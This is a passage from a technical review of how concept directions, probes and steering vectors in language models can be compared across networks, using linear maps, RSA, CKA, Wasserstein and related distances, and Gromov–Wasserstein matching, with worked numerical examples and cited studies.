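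Gemma's mean differences barely separated the labels, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding them to the model's activations still changed its behaviour in the intended way.

### Carrying both kinds of direction

Three models give six ordered pairs, so two concepts give twelve tests of transfer. The researchers fitted ridge maps on neutral text, as the previous section described, and used the correct rule for each kind of direction. For reading, they carried a probe with a well-chosen λ and calculated

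(AUROC of the carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the native probe − 0.5).

For steering, they transferred the mean difference to the target network and divided its effect by the effect of the target's own mean difference, again comparing the two at equal side effects. A value of 100% means the transferred direction steers as well as the target's own.

| Source → target | Truthfulness: reading | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: reading | Sentiment: steering |
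|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes carried from one network to another kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC, and carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the native steering effect. The probes kept the larger share in 11 of the 12 tests.

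The comparison favours reading over steering, however, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and the native probes were close to that limit. A native probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a separation d′ of about 2.66. If a carried probe loses a third of that separation, its AUROC falls only to about 0.895, which is still 84% of the native probe's above-chance score. Measured by d′, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native probes' separation. This was higher than the steering figure in all six truthfulness tests but only three of the six sentiment tests.

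Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which predicted activations much less accurately on the concept texts than on neutral text. But a map's fit (R²) on the concept texts is a poor guide to whether a particular concept will transfer. For truthfulness, the map from Llama to Gemma had the best fit (0.26) and the weakest steering (44%), while the map from Gemma to Qwen had the worst fit (0.13) and the strongest steering (69%).

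Before the experiment, the researchers set thresholds of 80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak sharing. By these rules, nine of the twelve results are inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the thresholds. One result, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, counts as shared for reading but not for steering. Two results, sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen, count as shared for both. No result could have counted as shared for neither, because that verdict also required a map that fitted the concept texts nearly as well as neutral text, and no map did. The twelve results come from only three models, so they are not independent.

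A third concept supports the same tendency. The researchers asked each model 4,000 factual questions and computed directions for whether it could reach a correct answer. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of above-chance AUROC, or 82% to 92% of d′. The corresponding mean differences are meant to make a model say "I don't know" instead of guessing. When carried, they had 30% to 79% of the native effect on questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent. Probes kept a larger share than mean differences in all six pairs, whether measured by AUROC or d′. Overall, probes probably transfer more reliably than mean differences between these models, but the size of the gap is uncertain and may be small for sentiment.

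These results also suggest another possible explanation for Gemma's poor scores in the anchor experiment. Gemma may represent these concepts in a way that other models' probes can detect but that cosines with anchors largely miss. Probes transferred to Gemma 3 with a ridge map did well, even though Gemma 3's own mean differences were poor probes. Kim and Han used an earlier Gemma model, but both their measures depend on cosines, which a few high-variance directions can dominate.

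### Does the type of map matter?

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared several maps on the same task. They started from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B whose roughly 16,000 features already had written descriptions. They mapped these features into another model, hoping to find and steer concepts there without labelled examples. They fitted the maps on 500,000 short passages of general text.

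They chose ten concepts and measured how much more often steering made the output mention each one, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. With the Procrustes map, the score was about 24 in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B, and 27 to 55 in single layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering five Llama layers at once raised it to 85, compared with 48 for a map made from correlations, 7 for least squares and 2 for random directions. The score takes the best result over all the strengths tried and counts any clear mention of the concept, so it does not penalise incoherent text. It is therefore not comparable with the steering percentages above, which were measured with side effects held constant.

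The weak result for least squares probably reflects how Puri and colleagues fitted it. In another test, they used each map to look for 454 Llama units with known meanings and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the correct unit, so a perfect score is 1. With 10,000 passages, least squares and Procrustes both scored 0.85. With 500,000, Procrustes rose to 0.97 but least squares fell to 0.03. More data should not normally make a regression this much worse. A likely cause is that many autoencoder features are rarely active, so least squares gives them large, unreliable weights. A ridge penalty would limit those weights, but the comparison did not include one.

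*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares Procrustes with ridge, but only for reading. In ten of the twelve tests, probes carried by the Procrustes map kept 80% to 95% of their above-chance AUROC, about the same as with ridge. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with Procrustes but 86% and 91% with ridge. A rotation is often sufficient, but some pairs of models seem to need stretching too.

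Murphy and Brostow's Jacobian-based study, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. A rotation alone achieved most of the agreement on steering vectors' side effects that more flexible maps did. Agreement on side effects is a harder test than success at steering, because two vectors can promote the same concept but change the rest of the output differently.

### What successful transfer shows

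Suppose a map between two networks is fitted without the concept's labels. If a direction it carries over works in the target network, the two networks must share some structure relevant to the concept. But the carried direction need not match the target's own. The sentiment mean differences carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had 72% and 70% of the native steering effect. This is probably because most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and the carried vectors agree with the part that is related to it.

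Successful steering is even weaker evidence that two activation clouds have the same shape. Networks A and C from the first section have the same mean difference, but their clouds are stretched in different directions. Suppose the map between them leaves every vector unchanged. Adding A's mean difference to C's concept-absent activations then moves their mean exactly onto C's concept-present mean, so the transfer is perfect by this test even though the clouds have different shapes.

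Whether a probe carried from A to C reveals the difference depends on which direction it uses. A's Fisher discriminant, (0.5, 4), has an AUROC of only about 0.67 in C, compared with 0.998 for C's own discriminant, so it keeps about a third of the above-chance score. But A's mean difference, used as a probe, has an AUROC of 0.94 in C, higher than its 0.81 in A.

Even perfect transfer of a covariance-adjusted probe provides very little information about the covariance. If the activations within each label are Gaussian, the probe's AUROC depends on the within-label covariance Σ_W only through wᵀΣ_W w, the variance of the probe's scores within a label. This variance is a single weighted sum of the entries of Σ_W, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries at width 4,096.

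## Comparing relations among concepts without a map

Fitting a map between two networks requires choosing text, layers and penalties, and each choice can change where a concept's direction ends up in the other network. Researchers can avoid the map by comparing relations among concepts instead. They measure how similar many concepts are to one another within each network, where all the vectors share one coordinate system, and then check whether the pattern of similarities is the same in both networks.

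### Two ways to compare tables

Neuroscientists use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare brain recordings with each other and with computational models. *Representational geometry* explains the appeal. Comparing activity patterns directly would mean matching individual neurons to individual units of a model, which is difficult and usually takes a separate set of data. Comparing tables of dissimilarities avoids that step. For neural networks, the method works like this:

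1. Choose n concepts and compute one vector for each in both networks.
2. In each network, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of concepts, such as 1 minus their cosine. The result is a symmetric table D with n rows, n columns and zeros on the diagonal.
3. Correlate the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal in one table with the matching entries in the other:

RSA = corr(Dᴬᵢⱼ, Dᴮᵢⱼ) over all pairs i < j.

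The tables have the same size even if the networks have different widths. Many researchers compare them with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the entries. Using cosines instead of 1 minus the cosine in both tables gives the same result.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products. Put one network's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the other's in the rows of Y, and subtract the average row from each. The tables of dot products are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and linear CKA is

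CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. This is the cosine between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either network leaves it unchanged. Under certain conditions it is equivalent to a whitened version of RSA, according to *System identification of neural systems* (2023).

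### Three concepts worked by hand

Suppose networks P, Q and R have these vectors for three concepts. Each network's vectors already average to zero, so we don't need to subtract their mean.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | (2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Warmth | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Caution | (−1, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, −2) |
| Cosine of honesty and warmth | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.45 |
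| Cosine of honesty and caution | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Cosine of warmth and caution | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

Q is P rotated by 90 degrees, with a third coordinate that is always zero. The pairwise cosines and dot products are the same in P and Q, so RSA and CKA are both 1.

R is P with its second axis doubled. Warmth and caution are the most similar pair in P but the least similar pair in R, and the correlation between the two columns of cosines is −1. (With three pairs, two of them tied, it could only be 1 or −1.) For CKA, P's table of dot products has the rows (4, −2, −2), (−2, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2), and R's has (4, −2, −2), (−2, 5, −3) and (−2, −3, 5). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 52, so

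CKA = 52 / (√40 × √100) ≈ 0.82.

The two scores differ so much because CKA also counts the diagonal, which contains the squared lengths, and because CKA can never be negative. CKA can therefore be 0.82 even when the order of similarities is reversed. Least squares would map P onto R perfectly, but RSA and CKA both count the stretch as a difference.

### Equal tables imply a rotation

If two networks have the same table of dot products for a set of concepts, some rotation or reflection takes every vector in one network to its counterpart in the other. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give a short proof. Let vᵢ and wᵢ be the vectors for concept i in the two networks. For any weights aᵢ,

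‖Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ‖² = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼvᵢᵀvⱼ = Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼwᵢᵀwⱼ = ‖Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ‖².

The rule that sends each combination Σ aᵢvᵢ to Σ aᵢwᵢ is a consistent linear map. If two sets of weights give the same vector in the first network, the combination weighted by their difference has length zero in both networks, so the two sets also give the same vector in the second. The map preserves all lengths, so it is a rotation or reflection, and Procrustes fitted to these vectors without centring would have zero error. Rotations and reflections preserve dot products, so if the tables differ, neither can map the first set of vectors to the second.

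Gideoni and colleagues also show that if we divide each centred table by its norm, the squared difference between the two is 2(1 − CKA). A CKA of 1 therefore means that the two sets of centred vectors match exactly after a rotation and a uniform change of scale. An RSA of 1 is weaker evidence, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change a correlation.

Comparing tables is a stricter test than fitting an unrestricted linear map, because when there are fewer concepts than dimensions, such a map can usually match the concept vectors exactly.

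Gideoni and colleagues compared tables of cosines for photographs and their captions. Two text models' cosines for the same pairs of captions typically differed by 0.05. A text model's cosines for the captions differed from a vision model's cosines for the photographs by 3.3 times as much. They attribute the larger difference to the data, because a photograph and its caption contain different information.

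### A comparison of 1,036 concepts

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to 1,036 concepts, each a contrast such as admitting an error versus hiding it. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each contrast, in five languages. The researchers ran the same stories through Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, averaged the activations over each story, and computed a mean difference for each concept. Within each model, they then computed the cosine for all 536,130 pairs of concepts.

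The tables agreed closely for all three pairs of models throughout the middle third of their layers. For a more detailed check, the researchers computed the rank correlation between models of each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 concepts. The median was 0.987, and nine in ten concepts scored above 0.967. Procedural concepts had the lowest correlations, such as 0.868 for "exact closed-form solution", while "active listening" exceeded 0.994. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that broad questions about which concepts lie near each other can be answered using one of these models without checking the others.

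A few broad contrasts determine most of the table, so the agreement is less detailed than half a million cosines might suggest. The researchers split Qwen's concept vectors, scaled to length 1, into principal directions. The largest roughly separates good conduct from bad. If direction k has a share sₖ of the vectors' total squared length, the sum of the squared cosines is proportional to Σ sₖ². The researchers report that the effective number of directions, 1/Σ sₖ², is 10.3, so Σ sₖ² is about 0.097. The top six directions have 64% of the total squared length and each of the others has less than 2.5%, so the others add at most 0.36 × 0.025 = 0.009 to Σ sₖ². Six directions therefore account for more than 90% of the sum of the squared cosines. Llama and Gemma have closely matching versions of all six, so the three models could have very similar tables even if they differed in many other ways.

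Using the same stories in every model also favours agreement, since Eldagla and colleagues found that changing the text generator can change a concept's direction considerably. The two sides of a contrast also tend to use different words. A scorer based only on word counts separated them with a median AUROC of 0.986, so models that encoded only which words appeared might produce similar tables. For ten concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words in the English stories, and eight of Qwen's ten vectors kept a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals, so a few distinctive words are not the whole explanation. A stronger control would compute the whole table from word counts and compare it with the models' tables.

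Similar tables also do not mean that the vectors have the same effects. Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 output words that each vector promotes most in each model. For the same concept, two models' lists shared only about one word on average. That is far more than chance, and differences in vocabulary explain some of the mismatch, but the overlap was no greater for concepts whose relations matched best. One model can reasonably stand in for another on questions about which concepts are neighbours, but not on whether a probe or steering vector tested in one model will work in the next.

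Agreement also seems to depend on how capable the models are. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 67 language models descriptions of everyday objects and had them supply the word for each object. They used the activation for each description as the object's vector. Models that got more than 70% of the words right had similar tables, while the tables of models below 50% differed from one another. The closer a model's table was to that of Llama 3 70B, the better it tended to do on other language and reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.83).

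### Differences between concepts after a rotation

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, also studied relations among concepts, but they fitted a rotation between models to compare the directions themselves. They used 19 language models and 25 vision models, and their concepts were categories such as "dog" and "cat". In each model, they subtracted the mean, kept 500 principal components and whitened them. They then fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of models on 10,000 concepts and tested it on other concepts.

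If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' vectors for concept i after the rotation, the position score is cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) and the displacement score is cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ). The displacement score measures whether the step from "cat" to "dog" has the same direction in both models.

| Pairs of models | Position score | Displacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 |
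| One of each | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between items but not the items' locations. But most of the gap between the displacement and position scores probably comes from how they computed the position score. After fitting the rotation, they added each model's own mean back to its vectors, and two models' means may not point the same way. A mismatch lowers the position score but doesn't affect the displacement score, where the means cancel.

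Without the means, the two scores should be nearly equal. The vectors would then average to zero, so for two concepts drawn at random,

E[(aᵢ − aⱼ)ᵀ(bᵢ − bⱼ)] = 2E[aᵢᵀbᵢ] and E‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² = 2E‖aᵢ‖².

Taking differences doubles both the dot product and the squared lengths, so their ratio stays the same. The position score for two language models would then also be about 0.91. Adding back two perpendicular means, each about 1.24 times a typical concept's distance from the centre, would be enough to lower it to 0.36.

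The displacement score of 0.91 is still strong evidence of shared structure. Models with random weights scored near zero, and the test concepts were not used to fit the rotation, although closely related categories could appear in both the fitting and test sets. Part of the high score comes from averaging many items into each concept, since the score for individual captions was 0.73. Whitening also removed differences in overall spread before the comparison, so the result does not show that a rotation alone would match the original activations this well.

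### CKA within and across model families

Many researchers apply CKA to individual inputs instead of concept averages, and the agreement can then be much weaker. In a small comparison of six language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, CKA on 10,000 text samples averaged 0.605 across layers for two Llama models. For pairs from different families (Llama, Pythia, Gemma and Qwen), it averaged only 0.05 to 0.11, and the best pair of layers reached 0.22. These scores leave out the diagonal, because each input's match with itself inflates CKA. The weak similarity between families was not accidental, since none of 500 random shufflings of the inputs scored as high. Shang and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues also found only a very weak trend towards convergence with CKA.

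A low CKA does not necessarily mean that the networks share little. Written in terms of covariances, the standard version is

CKA = ‖C_BA‖² / (‖C_A‖ ‖C_B‖),

so directions with high variance count far more than the rest. Suppose two networks share 100 directions with variance 1, and each also has one private direction with variance 30. A linear map could predict 77% of one network's variance from the other, but CKA is only 100/1,000 = 0.1. If they instead share only the direction with variance 30 and each have 100 private directions with variance 1, CKA is 900/1,000 = 0.9, although the map could predict just 23%.

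Timkey and van Schijndel showed that some language models have a few dominant coordinates. A low CKA between families is therefore compatible with the successful probe transfer described in the previous section, although the models in that section were also larger.

### What one average vector per concept leaves out

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that scores such as CKA give only a coarse view of similarity and do not identify which features two networks share. Looking at one concept's similarities at a time, as Scherbakov and colleagues did, partly solves this problem, but it cannot reveal differences in spread because averaging has already removed them.

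Suppose networks A and C from the first section represent many concepts, and each concept has the same mean difference in both. Suppose also that A's clouds are always long along the first axis and C's along the second. Every cosine and dot product between concepts is then identical in the two networks, so RSA and CKA are both 1. But reading the original concept along its mean difference gives an AUROC of 0.81 in A and 0.94 in C.

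Adding more concepts to the table would not reveal the difference. At a width of 4,096, the table's 1,036 mean differences would contain about 4.2 million numbers, half as many as the within-class covariance of a single concept. Filling the table with whitened cosines would help, because these depend on the covariance. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a plain cosine of 0.6 in both networks, but a whitened cosine of −0.6 in A and 0.97 in C. The table could also compare individual examples of one concept instead of averages, as a later section describes, but the chance level for those scores needs to be chosen carefully, because even untrained networks can score high.

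## Measuring the distance between activation distributions

Networks A and C differ only in how the examples of each concept spread, so a researcher can tell them apart only by measuring the distance between whole activation distributions. The result depends on which distance measure the researcher uses and how they align the two networks' coordinates.

### The Gaussian Wasserstein distance

Suppose two clouds, P and Q, already share a coordinate system. The Wasserstein distance treats them as piles of earth and measures the least effort needed to turn one pile into the other. A transport plan pairs points X in P with points Y in Q until the pairs use up both clouds. The version used here takes the plan with the smallest average squared distance between partners:

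W²(P, Q) = min E‖X − Y‖².

Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, trace the idea to 1781, when Gaspard Monge studied how to move earth with the least effort. If both clouds are Gaussian, the minimum has an exact formula:

W² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + B²(Σ_P, Σ_Q), where

B²(Σ_P, Σ_Q) = tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q − 2 tr (Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2).

The mean term is the squared distance between the centres. B is the Bures distance, which depends only on the covariances. When the two clouds have the same principal axes, B² is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those axes.

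Networks A and C have the same means, so the mean term is 0 for both labels. Along the two axes, A's standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, and C's are 0.5 and 2. For each label, therefore,

B² = (2 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 2)² = 4.5.

The cheapest plan shrinks A's deviations from the mean to a quarter of their size along the first axis and makes them four times as large along the second. Each change costs 2.25. (Some steering methods apply such a plan to activations, as a later section describes.)

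The formula needs only means and covariances, so researchers also use it for clouds that are not Gaussian. The Fréchet inception distance, for example, commonly uses it to compare a single network's activations on real and generated images. Duong and colleagues point out that for non-Gaussian clouds the formula still gives a valid distance between means and covariances, but no longer the optimal transport distance between the clouds. A coordinate that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal one, so the formula gives a distance of 0, although the true W² is about 0.40.

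Estimating the true distance directly from activations takes far more examples than most studies have, but some researchers do it for small sets of activations. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) looks for where a model's correct and incorrect solutions to a problem diverge. It compares short stretches of activations by a Wasserstein distance because the cosine between their averages would ignore the rest of the distribution.

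The Bures distance is most sensitive to directions with high variance. If the variance along one axis is 100 in one network and 121 in the other, the axis adds (10 − 11)² = 1 to B². An axis with variances of 0.01 and 0.25 adds only (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.16, although one variance is 25 times the other. This is a drawback for studying concepts, because a concept can be easiest to read from a low-variance axis.

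### Energy distance, maximum mean discrepancy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

The energy distance does not require a transport plan. It compares the typical distance between the clouds with the typical distances within them:

E² = E‖X − Y‖^q − ½E‖X − X′‖^q − ½E‖Y − Y′‖^q,

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q, and q is a number the researcher chooses. For q between 0 and 2, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. At q = 2, as Duong and colleagues show, the terms that involve the spread cancel and E is exactly the distance between the means. For one label in networks A and C, E² is therefore 0 at q = 2 but about 0.16 at q = 1.

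Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distances with a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

If k is the dot product, MMD² is the squared distance between the means. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), which can detect any difference between distributions, but the result depends on the width s. For A and C, MMD² is 0.16 when s = 1, but 0.001 when s = 10 and 0.005 when s = 0.1. When s is large, the kernel is almost a linear function of squared distance, so again only the means matter. When s is small, the kernel is close to zero for almost every pair of points, whether they come from the same cloud or different ones.

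The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average over P of log(p/q), where p and q are the two probability densities. For Gaussian clouds in d dimensions it equals

½ [tr(Σ_Q⁻¹Σ_P) + (μ_P − μ_Q)ᵀΣ_Q⁻¹(μ_P − μ_Q) − d + ln(det Σ_Q / det Σ_P)].

The KL divergence is the only one of these measures that stays the same when any invertible linear map is applied to both clouds. But it can change when P and Q swap places, so it isn't strictly a distance. It also becomes infinite when the clouds do not overlap. Suppose two round clouds have centers 1 apart and variance v in every direction. The KL divergence is 1/(2v), which grows without limit as the clouds shrink to points, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. Duong and colleagues reject KL for this reason. The same problem arises when a study has fewer examples than dimensions, because the estimated Σ_Q then has no inverse.

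KL also gives much more weight to low-variance axes than the Bures distance does. For the variances 0.25 and 0.01, KL is 10.4 in one direction and 1.1 in the other, but for 121 and 100 it is only about 0.01.

| Measure | What it detects | Main weakness | A to C, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | Shifts | Ignores spread | 0 |
| Gaussian Wasserstein, squared | Shifts and differences in covariance | Ignores all other differences in shape | 4.5 |
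| Energy distance with q = 1, squared | Any difference | Does not separate shift from spread | 0.16 |
| MMD with Gaussian kernel, s = 1, squared | Any difference | Depends heavily on s | 0.16 |
| KL divergence | Any difference | Infinite for separate points and flat clouds | 7.03 |

The values in the last column have different units, so a larger number does not mean a more sensitive measure.

### Comparing the labels inside each network

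A researcher can avoid the coordinate problem by measuring the distance between the concept-present and concept-absent distributions inside each network, then comparing the two results. The choice of measure matters here too. Within each network, both labels have the same covariance, so the Bures term is zero and W² is 5 in both A and C. The KL divergence reduces to ½ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ, which is 2.5 in A and 8.1 in C. The higher value reflects that the concept is easier to read in C.

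Dividing a Wasserstein distance by the spread has a similar effect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) projects activations onto a concept direction and measures the Wasserstein distance between the projections of posts with and without a moral label. The paper divides this distance by the standard deviation within groups to make it comparable across models, because the sizes of activations and concept vectors vary by orders of magnitude. For two bell curves of equal width, the result is d′, the distance between their means in standard deviations. Along Δμ, d′ is 1.24 in A and 2.24 in C.

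These comparisons measure how well each network separates the labels. Checking whether the activation distributions are elongated in corresponding directions also requires a map between the networks.

### One rotation for all the clouds

Duong and colleagues' stochastic shape metrics combine a distance between clouds with a search for the best rotation. They designed them for networks that respond to each input with some randomness, so that each input produces a cloud. For a concept, each label can take the place of an input. The calculation has five steps:

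1. Estimate a mean and covariance for every input in both networks.
2. Optionally subtract each network's overall mean or rescale its activations. If the widths differ, project both networks onto the same number of principal components.
3. Choose a rotation or reflection T and apply it to all of the second network's clouds.
4. For each input, compute α‖μ_A − Tμ_B‖² + (2 − α)B²(Σ_A, TΣ_BTᵀ), where A and B stand for the two networks.
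5. Average over the inputs, find the T that makes the average smallest, and take the square root.

The weight α ranges from 0 to 2. The expression in step 4 depends only on the covariances at α = 0, equals the squared Gaussian Wasserstein distance at α = 1, and depends only on the means at α = 2.

T must be the same for every input, because if each cloud could have its own rotation, the comparison would not reflect how the clouds lie relative to one another. To find T, Duong and colleagues rewrite the Bures distance as the smallest value of ‖Σ_A^(1/2) − TΣ_B^(1/2)U‖ over rotations and reflections U. They alternate between finding the best U for each input with T fixed and finding the best T with every U fixed. Each step is a Procrustes problem with an exact solution, although the alternation may settle on a T that is not the best overall. The matrices U are used only to compute the Bures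 distance and do not describe how the networks' coordinates correspond.

The result is a true distance. It is symmetric, it is zero only when a single T matches all the means and covariances included at the chosen α, and it obeys the triangle inequality (the distance between two networks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third). This justifies clustering networks or predicting a network's properties from its nearest neighbours.

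### Fitting the rotation to the concept in A and C

In networks A and C, fitting T on the concept's own clouds makes them look more alike than they are. Suppose a researcher uses α = 1 and turns C by an angle θ about the origin, where the concept-absent clouds have their centres. The concept-absent mean stays put and the concept-present mean moves by a squared distance of 10(1 − cos θ). The average squared distance over the two labels is then

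5(1 − cos θ) + 8.5 − 2√(4 + 14.06 sin²θ).

The first part comes from the means and the rest from the covariances.

| Change applied to C | Mean term | Bures term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Quarter turn | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Best rotation (about 51 degrees) | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Best reflection (across a line at about 37 degrees) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The best rotation is a compromise that matches neither the means nor the covariances. It removes about a quarter of the original difference of 4.5, and more than half of what remains is a difference between the means, which were identical before the fit. If the method allows reflections, as Duong and colleagues' usual version does, 87% of the difference disappears, leaving 0.58. This figure is more relevant for networks with many dimensions, where a rotation can have the same effect as a reflection. For example, if A and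 C had a third coordinate that was always zero, a rotation through it could flip the plane over.

Setting α to 2 or 0 does not solve the problem. The distance is 0 in both cases, but the best angle is 0 degrees with α = 2 and 90 degrees with α = 0. Someone who reported only these two results might conclude that A and C match in both respects, although no single rotation or reflection achieves both matches. Duong and colleagues built a simulated three-input example that behaves the same way.

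A safer approach is to fit T on neutral text and keep it fixed while measuring the concept. If the networks' coordinates already agree on neutral text, the difference is 4.5 and lies entirely in the covariances. If C's coordinates are a quarter turn away from A's on that text, the difference is 5 and lies entirely in the means. Fitting one T to hundreds of concepts at once would also help, because T could not adapt to the quirks of each.

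### Experiments with stochastic shape metrics

The 99 toy networks in Duong and colleagues' test, described earlier, combined 11 degrees of correlation with 9 cloud sizes. RSA and CKA failed, as did other measures based on means, while the energy distance (q = 1) gave similar results to the shape metric with α = 1.

RSA also failed when the researchers weighted distances by the inverse of the noise covariance. This failure probably comes from the design of the test rather than a flaw in the earlier suggestion that whitened similarities would distinguish A from C. The five means lay along a straight line, so if a network's clouds all have the same covariance, whitening multiplies every distance between its means by the same number. This doesn't affect the RSA result, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. When the means vary in several directions, whitening can also change their relative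 distances.

The largest experiment on trained networks used 1,800 variational autoencoders, which represent each image as a Gaussian distribution instead of a point. They covered six training objectives, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. Duong and colleagues predicted each network's objective and regularisation strength from its nearest neighbours. Many of these predictions were more accurate when the distance included covariances than when it used means alone. The energy distance, estimated from 64 samples per image, predicted no better than the means alone and sometimes worse. The networks differed mainly in their covariances before training and in their means afterwards.

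The researchers also trained 339 image classifiers with different amounts of noise added to patches of the images. They added random noise to each test image many times to produce a cloud of activations for it. Distances based on means and distances based on covariances arranged the classifiers in clearly different ways. The combined distance with α = 1 gave an arrangement much like the one from means alone, so a combined distance can hide a difference in covariance that a distance based only on covariances would show.

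In recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice, the animals differed about as much in covariance as in mean, and the two kinds of difference were only weakly correlated. Covariance differences were larger for simple striped patterns, and mean differences were larger for natural scenes.

These 2022 results show that spread can contain information about a network that the means lack. They are only indirect evidence about concepts in language models, because the clouds came from noise in the network or the image, whereas the cloud for a concept such as truthfulness comes from different statements. Two networks could respond differently to noise and still arrange true statements similarly.

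Researchers still use shape distances, but often without comparing activation distributions. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses one activation per image to compare image networks that start from the same weights and train on differently altered images. Its distance is equivalent to a normalised Bures similarity between tables of similarities among inputs. A method can therefore involve the Bures distance without measuring how a concept's examples spread.

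### Matching items without knowing the pairs

Shape metrics require the researcher to know which cloud in one network corresponds to which in the other. Gromov–Wasserstein matching tries to work out the correspondence. Ordinary transport measures distances from points in one cloud to points in the other, so it needs a shared space. Gromov–Wasserstein uses only distances within each network. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in one network and D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the other, it finds the plan Γ that minimises

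Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ over all i, j, k and l.

Γᵢₖ is the amount of item i that the plan assigns to item k. The sum is large when the plan matches two items that are far apart in one network to two that are close together in the other. When the plan must match items one to one, the problem is closely related to finding the pairing with the highest CKA. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) proves that the two objectives differ only by a term that is linear in the pairing.

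A plan can get a perfect score and still pair the wrong concepts. In network P from the previous section, warmth and caution are equally far from honesty, so swapping them leaves every distance unchanged. Matching P to its rotated copy Q therefore scores zero whether or not the plan confuses them. The method also ignores rotation in each comparison separately. One label's cloud in A has the same internal distances as its counterpart in C, because each is a quarter turn of the other. The method can detect the difference between the networks only if it uses both labels together.

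The search is also difficult because the objective is non-convex, so an algorithm can get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best. (Seyedi and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, but the proof they appear to rely on has since changed and now establishes only non-convexity, as *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) notes.) The usual remedy is to add a term that favours spread-out plans and to start from many random plans. Standard solvers are slow on large datasets and have to start again for new items. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) trains a solver that can match new items without repeating the whole search.

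Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used the method to compare 27 image networks with people. The human distances among 1,854 everyday objects came from 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. For each network, the researchers ran the search 500 times, kept the plan with the lowest Gromov–Wasserstein distance, and counted how many objects it matched to themselves, compared with about 0.05% expected from guessing.

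The best networks were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Several matched about 20% of the objects correctly, and one reached 26.2%. Some networks trained on labelled images reached about 10%, while none trained on images alone did better than chance. RSA hardly distinguished these groups: its correlations with the human distances were about 0.4 for networks trained with labels and for most of those trained on images alone, and about 0.5 for CLIP. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps networks learn fine distinctions between objects, and that RSA can give similar scores to a network that captures these distinctions and one that captures only broad categories.

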